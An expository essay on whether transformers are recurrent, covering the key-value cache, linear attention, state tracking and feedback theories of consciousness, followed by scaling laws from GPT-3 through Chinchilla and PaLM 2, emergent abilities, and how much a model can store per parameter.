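In an old type of recurrent network designed by Jordan, the network's outputs return as input. In Elman's better-known design, the activations of the hidden units do. A language model that is writing text resembles Jordan's network because each token it produces becomes part of its input, but this feedback carries little information. PaLM chooses each token from 256,000 entries, so a token conveys at most 18 bits, while one of its hidden states, with 18,432 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up about 295,000 bits.

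The loop also exists only during generation. During pretraining and when the model processes a prompt, the text is already available, so the network doesn't receive its own output. Robin Sloan's essay *Winter Garden* points out that the loop is ordinary program code outside the forward pass.

The second premise comes from Katharopoulos and colleagues. They replace the exponential in the attention weights with a dot product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ turns a query or key into a list without negative numbers. The layer then needs only two running sums:

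$$s_i = s_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top}, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)$$

The output at position $i$ is $\phi(q_i)\cdot s_i$ divided by $\phi(q_i)\cdot z_i$. Suppose three tokens have the transformed keys (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and their values are 3, 5 and 1. Then $s$ is (8, 7) and $z$ is (2, 3). For a transformed query of (1, 2), the output is 22/8, or 2.75. Comparing the query with each key separately gives weights of 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8 and the same output. At the fourth token the layer only has to update $s$ and $z$, so it can discard the earlier keys and values.

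PaLM instead uses ordinary softmax attention, for which $\phi$ would need infinitely many entries, so Katharopoulos and colleagues say their formulation covers softmax models only "in theory". A softmax layer can still update a state token by token, but that state is the key-value cache, which grows with the text.

The update is also weak, because a token adds the same amount whatever the sums already hold. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and each token names two cups to swap. The effect of a swap depends on where the ball is, so an update that ignores the current state cannot apply the swap.

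### The same text with and without the cache

Apart from rounding, a decoder-only model that always chooses the most probable token computes the same hidden states and writes the same answer with or without a key-value cache. With the cache, each pass after the first takes keys and values from earlier passes as input, so the model's later processing uses its own earlier state. Without it, only the tokens carry over between passes, and the network recomputes everything else.

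If recurrence is a property of the function the model computes, the cached and uncached runs cannot differ in whether they are recurrent, and the cache only saves computation. If it is a property of the process, only the cached run is recurrent, because it carries internal state forward. In that case, an engineer can remove the recurrence by turning off the cache, without changing the answer.

When a model receives its own finished answer as part of a prompt, it processes the whole text in one pass, without a loop from output to input. The hidden states are the same as when the model wrote the text, and they would also be the same if a person had written it. The loop therefore determines which text the network processes, but not how it processes that text.

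In the other variation, someone alters a cached value halfway through the answer. The change affects later tokens in the cached run but not in the uncached run, which recomputes the original value. The two runs are therefore different processes, even though they give the same result when nobody interferes.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess consciousness in AI, describes work by Beckmann and Butlin on the character a model adopts in a conversation. In that work, editing the stored activations from earlier turns changed what the model said it was.

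Even with caching, no layer passes information directly to a lower layer. Each layer's stored keys and values are used only by that layer at later positions, and its results go to the layers above. The output of PaLM's last layer at one token can therefore affect later hidden states only through the choice of the next token.

### Why an evolving state runs out of layers

The lack of a downward path has practical consequences, according to Mozer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind. They are concerned with state tracking, which means keeping a representation of a changing situation up to date. In their notation, each new state depends on the previous state and the new input:

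$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the cups example, suppose layer 5 computes where the ball is after the first swap. The position of the second swap can use that result only from layer 6 onwards, the position of the third can use the second's result only from layer 7, and so on. The 114th swap would use the last of PaLM's 118 layers, leaving none for the 115th.

A network can often avoid this one-by-one method. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so each layer can combine neighbouring rearrangements and halve the number left, which makes ten layers enough for 1,000 swaps. Mozer and colleagues describe the same shortcut for parity, but caution that training may not find such solutions even when they provably exist. Altabaa, for example, failed to train a network on eight-digit parity.

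Attention also lets a model look up earlier information instead of tracking it. Recurrent networks in the 1990s had notorious difficulty remembering one early item over a long gap, but a transformer attends to the item when the item is needed. A model can also track things such as the locations of two people separately, so an update to one need not wait for an update to the other.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two dialogues. In one, a user asked Gemini 3 in its fast mode to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number fits all three answers. In the other, the model in its thinking mode picked 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues say that other models may have been trained to avoid this particular failure.

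These errors are poor evidence of a shortage of layers, because the model failed to use information that was available from the first layer. The earlier guesses and answers were all in the text, and the model only had to compare 70 with 60 to avoid the contradiction. In the thinking mode, as the paper notes, the chosen number was also part of the input.

The other dialogue depends on the two meanings of *bank*. Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank when asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, but answered that it was "highly likely" he would find an ATM there.

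Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2025) found that Gemma2-9B's hidden state at the word *bank* was ambiguous in the shallow layers and settled on the riverbank meaning only in deeper ones. The shallow layers at later tokens cannot use what those deeper layers computed, so they may follow the familiar link between *bank* and *ATM* before the correct meaning is available.

Mozer and colleagues state that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models are much less prone to this error. They still regard the error as a sign of a fundamental limitation. Their explanation fits the Gemma experiments better than the dialogue. The model's first answer in the dialogue contained the words "river bank", so the right reading was already in the input as text when the question about the ATM came.

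A chain of thought avoids the shortage of layers, but Mozer and colleagues consider it wasteful for inferences that people make without effort, such as choosing the meaning of a word. They would rather build recurrence into the network. They argue from theory and earlier experiments, including those on Gemma2-9B, and do not compare how much computation the two approaches need.

### Kinds of recurrent transformer

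Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by what the recurrence runs over (layers, positions or both) and by how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrent step. The table shows some of their examples.

| Recurrence over | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Looped transformer | Recirculation | – |
| Positions | Block-recurrent transformer | Linear attention, Mamba | DeltaProduct |
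| Both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer | COCONUT |

A looped transformer sends every token through the same layers several times. This adds depth, but the model still can't track an unlimited series of changes, because all positions move up through the layers together. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, which adds the equivalent of 24 layers, enough to track 24 more swaps of the cups by the one-by-one method.

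A feedback transformer can pass what its deep layers computed at earlier positions to its shallow layers after every token. A recurrent memory transformer processes a block of text in parallel and passes a summary to the next block. COCONUT in effect carries out a chain of thought without words by feeding hidden states back in as input several times before producing the next token.

Models that feed a deep state back to shallow layers lose the parallel training that made transformers practical, because the network has to finish one token or block before it can start the next. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later, or passing a state between sentences instead of tokens. They also point to a modified version of DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, which trains in parallel and can still track states that an ordinary transformer cannot.

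They define a recurrence step as a dependency that prevents training on all positions in parallel, so an ordinary transformer's token-by-token generation doesn't count. Linear attention shouldn't count either, since Katharopoulos and colleagues designed it to train in parallel, but the classification includes it.

### Feedback and consciousness

Philosophers care about the classification because, on some theories, consciousness requires feedback. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a visual signal first travels from lower to higher areas of the brain without producing any experience, and experience arises when the higher areas send signals back.

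Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory uses a quantity called Φ, which measures how much of a system's causal influence on itself disappears when the system is divided into parts. Chandaria and colleagues show two networks of six on/off units from the theory's literature. The mostly feedforward one has a Φ of 0.48, and the highly recurrent one has a Φ of 11,452, in the theory's own unit of measurement.

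In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) considers the objection that current language models probably aren't conscious because they lack recurrent processing. He gives three replies.

Language models have a limited form of recurrence, because their outputs return as inputs. Chandaria and colleagues call this "a very shallow form of iteration". The causal mask gives a further reason to doubt that this is the recurrence Lamme's theory describes, in which the returning signal changes how the brain processes the same stimulus. In a decoder-only model, the hidden states at earlier positions never change, and each new token only adds its own states. A diffusion model such as LLaDA comes closer to Lamme's recurrence, because it recomputes every position after each round of predictions, though it too passes only tokens from one round to the next.

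Chalmers also replies that some forms of consciousness may be feedforward. This reply conflicts with the theories behind the objection, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts them. His third reply is that recurrent language models already exist, and he treats the objection as a challenge to build models with genuine recurrence and memory. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also find no genuine recurrence in a single pass but note that some transformer variants have it.

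Chalmers thought it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing. He gave the same odds for each of five other things that language models arguably lacked, including a body or senses and unified agency. If the six were independent, a system without any of them would have at most a 9% chance of being conscious, since $(2/3)^6 \approx 0.09$. He warned against taking the numbers seriously, but put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious below 10%. He thought the case against consciousness in future systems was much weaker.

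Later work has tried to define what kind of feedback would count. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived a list of indicators of consciousness from the main scientific theories. According to *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), the list includes "algorithmic recurrence" in the modules that process input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that older recurrent networks have this property in a limited sense and that a transformer's forward pass lacks it.

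*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a less strict, "pure" version of recurrent processing theory, in which any structured feedback may be enough for consciousness, whatever the system processes. A model that rereads its own chain of thought could arguably qualify.

Chandaria and colleagues reply differently in their report. They call transformers "fundamentally feedforward" but deny that this settles what they can do. They cite Gurnee and others (2026), who found a small, limited-capacity set of representations that many later layers use. In these respects it resembles a global workspace, which another theory holds to be the basis of consciousness. It works without feedback because the network's depth takes the place of time. Researchers dispute this interpretation, and Neel Nanda more cautiously describes the finding as a working memory. The finding also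 does little to satisfy recurrent processing theory, which requires the feedback itself.

For integrated information theory, the design of the language model hardly matters, because the theory concerns how physical parts affect each other, and software does not determine that. In an example that Chandaria and colleagues take from Findlay and others, a recurrent network of four units has a Φ of 391, while a computer of 117 units that produces exactly the same outputs has a Φ below 6. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network would therefore change little if it still ran on ordinary processors. Chips whose parts influence each other directly, as neurons do, would be more promising.

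### Which recurrence each conclusion needs

The word "recurrent" has four meanings in these arguments. Whether a model counts as recurrent depends on which meaning is used and on whether the model is processing a prompt in one pass or generating text.

| Meaning of "recurrent" | One pass | Generating without a cache | Generating with a cache | Conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden state returns to the same or a lower layer | No | No | No | A model can track a state for any length of time; a model meets Lamme's condition, read as a condition on the algorithm |
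| Stored internal results enter later passes | No | No | Yes | A causal transformer runs like a recurrent network |
| Output tokens return as input | No | Yes | Yes | A chain of thought adds computing power; Chalmers's reply about limited recurrence |
| Physical parts influence each other in both directions | Hardly, on ordinary chips | Hardly, on ordinary chips | Hardly, on ordinary chips | A model has a high Φ |

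An argument fails if it shows that a model is recurrent in one of these senses and then draws a conclusion that requires another. For example, the cache lets a transformer carry internal results forward, but it doesn't provide the downward feedback that Lamme's theory requires.

The forum post *Notes on Transformer Consciousness* considers what the cache would mean for a model that had experiences. Each part of the network does the same computation whether the model is reading a text or writing it, so the post concludes that the experience would be the same. Recomputing a deleted cache would then repeat any bad experience, so the post recommends keeping the cache for longer.

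The post labels this conclusion very speculative, and it holds only if experience depends solely on the computation at each position. If experience depends on output returning as input, reading a text would not reproduce the experience of writing it. If it depends on physical influence, as in integrated information theory, someone would have to examine the chips to tell whether the two runs are alike.

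## What PaLM, Chinchilla and PaLM 2 showed about size

The causal mask and the loop that feeds output tokens back as input work the same way in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 540 billion. From 2020 to 2023, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Meta trained language models of very different sizes and tested them on many of the same questions, and the results show what the extra parameters add. The best current models are far ahead of all of these, but the comparison is still useful because the size of each model and the amount of its training text are known or at least reported.

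### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameter count is one of three linked quantities. The others are the number of tokens in the training text and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many again, which makes six in all. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimate the compute for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

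$$C \approx 6ND$$

The rule leaves out the operations that compute the attention scores. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models with up to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the number of active parameters.

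For PaLM, the rule gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares PaLM with three earlier models and with its successor, PaLM 2. Gopher and Chinchilla are from DeepMind.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
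| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (April 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM 2 (May 2023, press figures) | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 10.6 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

Google says that PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM, but did not announce its parameter count or how much text it was trained on. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported the increase in training text, and Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* gives the token counts from that report as 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2 and 780 billion for PaLM. The figure of 340 billion parameters also comes from press reports. If the press figures are right, PaLM 2 had 63% of PaLM's parameters but took nearly three times as much compute to train.

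### The scaling laws of 2020

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one quantity held a model back, the loss followed a power law in that quantity:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

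$N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants. Because the exponents are small, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by only $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Halving the loss by compute alone would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much.

The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The number of layers limits how many steps that depend on each other the model can compute in one pass, but such steps evidently do little to reduce the average loss on web text.

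These laws also imply a way to divide a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of training tokens as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this approach, and several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of size.

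*From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length theory of deep learning from 2026, cautions that such laws are local empirical models rather than universal theorems, because their slopes can differ across ranges of size and data. The 2020 laws soon ran into this problem.

### How Chinchilla corrected them

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. In one, they trained each model size for four different lengths and picked out the lowest loss at every compute level. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a curve with a clear minimum. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

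$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few training tokens. Kaplan's formulas have no constant term.

All three methods in the Chinchilla paper gave nearly equal exponents for the growth of parameters and tokens with compute, between 0.46 and 0.54. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as many tokens. The ratio stays at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

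Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model and took the loss partway through a run, before the learning rate had come down, as the result of a shorter run. This made short runs look worse than they were. At small compute budgets, it would favor small models trained for longer. As budgets grew and the distortion faded, the best model size would seem to grow faster than it really did. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best division of compute between model size and training data shifts somewhat with scale.

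DeepMind tested the two recommendations with a budget of 10²¹ operations. The recommended size was 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and about 2.9 billion under the new one. The smaller model, trained on more tokens, reached a lower loss.

Chinchilla, the large-scale test, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens, using about the same compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

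Besides differing from Gopher in size and number of training tokens, Chinchilla also used an improved training algorithm, stored its parameters more precisely during training and drew on a slightly different mixture of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, changing only the algorithm and precision lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher may come from those changes.

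### What the formula implies for PaLM

DeepMind published its results a few days before Google announced PaLM, too late to change PaLM's design. Putting each model's figures into DeepMind's formula gives the following penalties.

| Model | Penalty for limited parameters | Penalty for limited tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
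| PaLM | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.92 |
| PaLM 2 (press figures) | 0.049 | 0.125 | 1.86 |

PaLM's predicted loss is barely lower than Chinchilla's, although PaLM took more than four times as much compute. The part of PaLM's predicted loss that comes from limited tokens is over four times the part that comes from limited parameters. Doubling PaLM's parameters would lower the predicted loss by 0.009, while doubling its tokens would lower it by 0.034. Either change would double the compute. By the same formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would match PaLM's predicted loss after training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, using less than a third of PaLM's compute.

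These figures are only illustrative, because DeepMind fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters, and PaLM has a different vocabulary and different training text. The three methods also disagree at PaLM's scale, recommending 11.0, 13.4 and 43.5 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, the last figure from the formula. Yet the reported uncertainty range for the formula's model-size exponent is only 0.001 wide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, also discusses these narrow ranges. The disagreement matters little for PaLM, because even the lowest recommendation is 14 times the number of tokens it was trained on.

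PaLM 2 moved in the direction the formula suggests. Google says it scaled the model and its training data in proportion to each other, which made PaLM 2 smaller than PaLM but better overall. Still, the press figures imply 10.6 tokens per parameter, only about half of Chinchilla's ratio. Either those figures are off or Google's own experiments pointed to a different optimum.

### Scores on shared tests

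Hoffmann and colleagues did not compare Chinchilla with PaLM. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, lists the two models' scores together, copied from each model's own paper.

| Test | Chinchilla 70B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.5% | 53.7% | 69.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, 64 examples in the prompt) | 35.5% | 27.6% | 39.6% |
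| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 83.7% | 84.8% | 88.0% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.9% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 80.8% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.3% |

The largest PaLM scored higher than Chinchilla on all six tests, but by only 3.3 points on average. On MMLU, its lead came mostly from the humanities, where it scored 77.0% to Chinchilla's 63.6%. The two were within two points of each other in science and mathematics and in the social sciences, and Chinchilla was ahead in the remaining subjects. PaLM needs nearly eight times as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, which is a lot for such a small lead.

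Some published scores do not belong in such a table. Chinchilla scored 82.3% on the RACE-H reading test and PaLM scored 49.1%. But DeepMind warns that its prompt format for RACE differs from GPT-3's, which the PaLM comparison follows.

The PaLM family shows more clearly what parameters add. Google trained all three sizes on the same number of tokens, so the larger models used more compute only because they had more parameters. MMLU accuracy rose from 25.4% at 8 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing, to 53.7% at 62 billion and 69.3% at 540 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores were 4.1%, 33.0% and 56.5%. On both tests, accuracy rose more between 8 and 62 billion parameters than between 62 and 540 billion.

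Training the same model for longer also helped on some tests. When Google continued training one copy of PaLM 62B, its MMLU score rose from 55.1% to 62.8% (these scores come from a separate evaluation, hence the small difference from the table). Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 15.9% to 23.7%, which closed three quarters of the gap to PaLM 540B. Scores on the four common-sense tests in the table barely changed.

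The content of the training data can matter more than the number of parameters or tokens. Google continued training PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages, about 5% of PaLM's original number of tokens, and called the result Minerva. On MATH, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1% and the original PaLM 540B scored 8.8%. LLaMA's largest model, with 65 billion parameters, beat PaLM 540B on most of the common-sense tests but scored 63.4% on MMLU, behind PaLM and Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues suspect it fell behind because its training data contained few books and academic papers.

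*Llama 2* (2023), a paper from Meta, reports that PaLM 2-L, the largest version of PaLM 2, scored 78.3% on MMLU, nine points above PaLM. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9%, about the same as PaLM, after training on 2 trillion tokens. That is close to the 1.9 trillion that DeepMind's formula says a model of that size needs to match PaLM. The close fit is partly luck, since the formula predicts loss, not MMLU scores.

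Google credits three advances for PaLM 2's improvement, including a more multilingual mixture of training text, and the press figures imply much more compute. PaLM 2's higher score therefore does not isolate the effect of its additional tokens. It does show that a model can outperform PaLM with fewer than 540 billion parameters.

### Why developers went past 20 tokens per parameter

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that many later models have trained on far more tokens per parameter, so that a small model could match a larger one and take less compute to run. Training takes about $6ND$ operations and using the model takes about $2N$ per token, so use has taken as much compute as training once the model has processed $3D$ tokens. For PaLM, that is 2.3 trillion tokens, which a popular service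 can reach quickly.

Touvron and colleagues made this argument for LLaMA. DeepMind had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, but LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version was still improving after a trillion. Llama 3 8B was later trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Scaling laws predict a smooth decline in loss, but scores on particular tasks do not always rise smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives some of their examples, with the scale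 at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from a chain of thought on mathematics problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
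| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context asks whether a word such as *bat* has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suggested that its decoder-only design or its next-token training might be the cause, and proposed trying a bidirectional model of similar size. PaLM kept the causal mask and next-token prediction. PaLM 62B also scored at chance, but PaLM 540B scored well above it, so the design had not made the task impossible.

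These examples are limited evidence about the effect of parameter count, because parameters and compute grow together in most model families and performance plotted against either looks much the same. Gopher and Chinchilla are an exception. Both did well on MMLU at about the same compute, although Gopher had four times as many parameters. This comparison suggests that compute is the better predictor, but it covers only two model families.

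The size at which a model starts to do better than chance is not fixed either. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance but GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not. They suggest that better training data or PaLM's way of splitting numbers into digits may be the reason. PaLM 8B was at chance on MMLU, but LLaMA's smallest model scored 35.1% with slightly fewer parameters and about the same compute.

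### How smooth progress can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the task is a sum with a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the answer counts only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$.

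In the following example, the loss per digit, $L$, halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, and $p = e^{-L}$.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.4 | 9% | 4.5 | 0.0006% |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 2.3 | 5% |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 1.3 | 22% |
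| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 86% | 0.7 | 47% |

The number of wrong digits falls by about one with each step. On a test of 100 sums, however, the two smallest models would probably get none right, and the three larger ones about 5, 22 and 47. Scoring only complete answers would therefore make the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the underlying improvement was gradual.

Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

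Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. Performance on the same outputs improved smoothly when measured by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to reach the right answer. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on complete answers.

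They then found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

This does not settle the PaLM case, because PaLM was not open to outside testing at the time and Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore its answers on Word in Context. They also say that some abilities might really appear abruptly. The explanation is plausible for PaLM, because Word in Context has only two possible answers. PaLM also came in only three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, so a gradual climb between 62 and 540 billion parameters would look like a jump.

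Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were near chance. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for emergence because it does not show why intermediate reasoning steps suddenly become better than random, or make it possible to predict when scores will rise.

### Findings since 2023

Later work has mostly agreed that scoring can create jumps, but not that it creates all of them. One objection is that the smoother measures can be misleading. If the right answer is 3,072, then 3,073 and 9,072 each have one wrong digit, though 3,073 is much closer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved steadily with scale at first and then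 levelled off. A smooth curve like this is of little use for predicting when a model will start to get answers right.

Other researchers looked for jumps using only continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small networks that learned addition and differed only in their random starting conditions. On longer sums, their results fell into two separate clusters, even when measured by the loss on the worst token of each answer. Networks of the same size and training can therefore differ sharply in what they learn, and the scoring method did not cause the difference. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of a network's internal workings. Both results come from small models, so they show that real jumps are possible but not that PaLM's were real.

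*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the task, how it is scored and how the model's training progresses. It also cites a 2024 study by Lu and others that attributes apparently emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) relates the jumps to loss instead of size. It tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam test, at successive stages of training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. If abilities depend on loss in this way, they don't appear at a fixed parameter count, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more tokens.

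## Facts and skills in a model's parameters

Some of what a model learns takes up space that better training can't save. Once a network has learned a method for a skill such as addition, it can use the same parameters for every sum. But it has to store a fact such as the year a museum opened, because no method can produce that year from other facts.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) uses founding years to show how much space such a fact needs. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of 526 possibilities, so specifying it takes about nine bits, or nine yes/no choices, since $2^9 = 512$. A thousand unrelated founding years therefore take about 9,000 bits, whatever the design of the network. Much of this information is probably stored in the feed-forward layers, which contain most of PaLM's parameters. Li cites several studies from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers found that these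 layers work like a lookup memory and located and edited single facts.

### How much one parameter can store

Measuring capacity requires training data that contains a known amount of information and no patterns. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a model that predicts a string better than chance must have stored part of it.

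Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. As they increased the amount of training data, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of the strings in the example.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li (Yuanzhi Li, not the Li above) trained models on facts in a fixed form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), instead of random strings. They found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, which stayed the same after they rounded every parameter to eight bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Their figure may be lower than Morris's because they counted knowledge that the model could use in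 other tasks, and using knowledge that way is harder than continuing a memorised string.

The rate also depends on the network and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris's approach to small transformers that had to memorise random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, PaLM's 540 billion parameters could hold 135 gigabytes, and at 3.6 bits they could hold 243 gigabytes. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the 1,080 gigabytes that the parameters take up. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so this capacity is 1.4 to 2.5 bits per token. The loss of 1.92 that DeepMind's formula predicts for PaLM corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, so it seems that even at the higher rate PaLM could not have stored its training text word for word.

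These figures are upper limits. Li cites Lu and others (2024), who found that the number of facts a model stores also grows with the number of passes over the training data. PaLM had few training tokens for its size, so it may have stored much less than it had room for.

### The Densing Law

Models can fit the same skills into fewer parameters as methods improve. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Densing Law, which a team at Tsinghua University published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. To calculate a model's capability density, the team fits a curve of test score against size for a set of reference models, finds the size at which the curve reaches the tested model's score, and divides that size by the tested model's actual size. If a reference model would need 12 billion parameters to match a 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller model has a density of 4.

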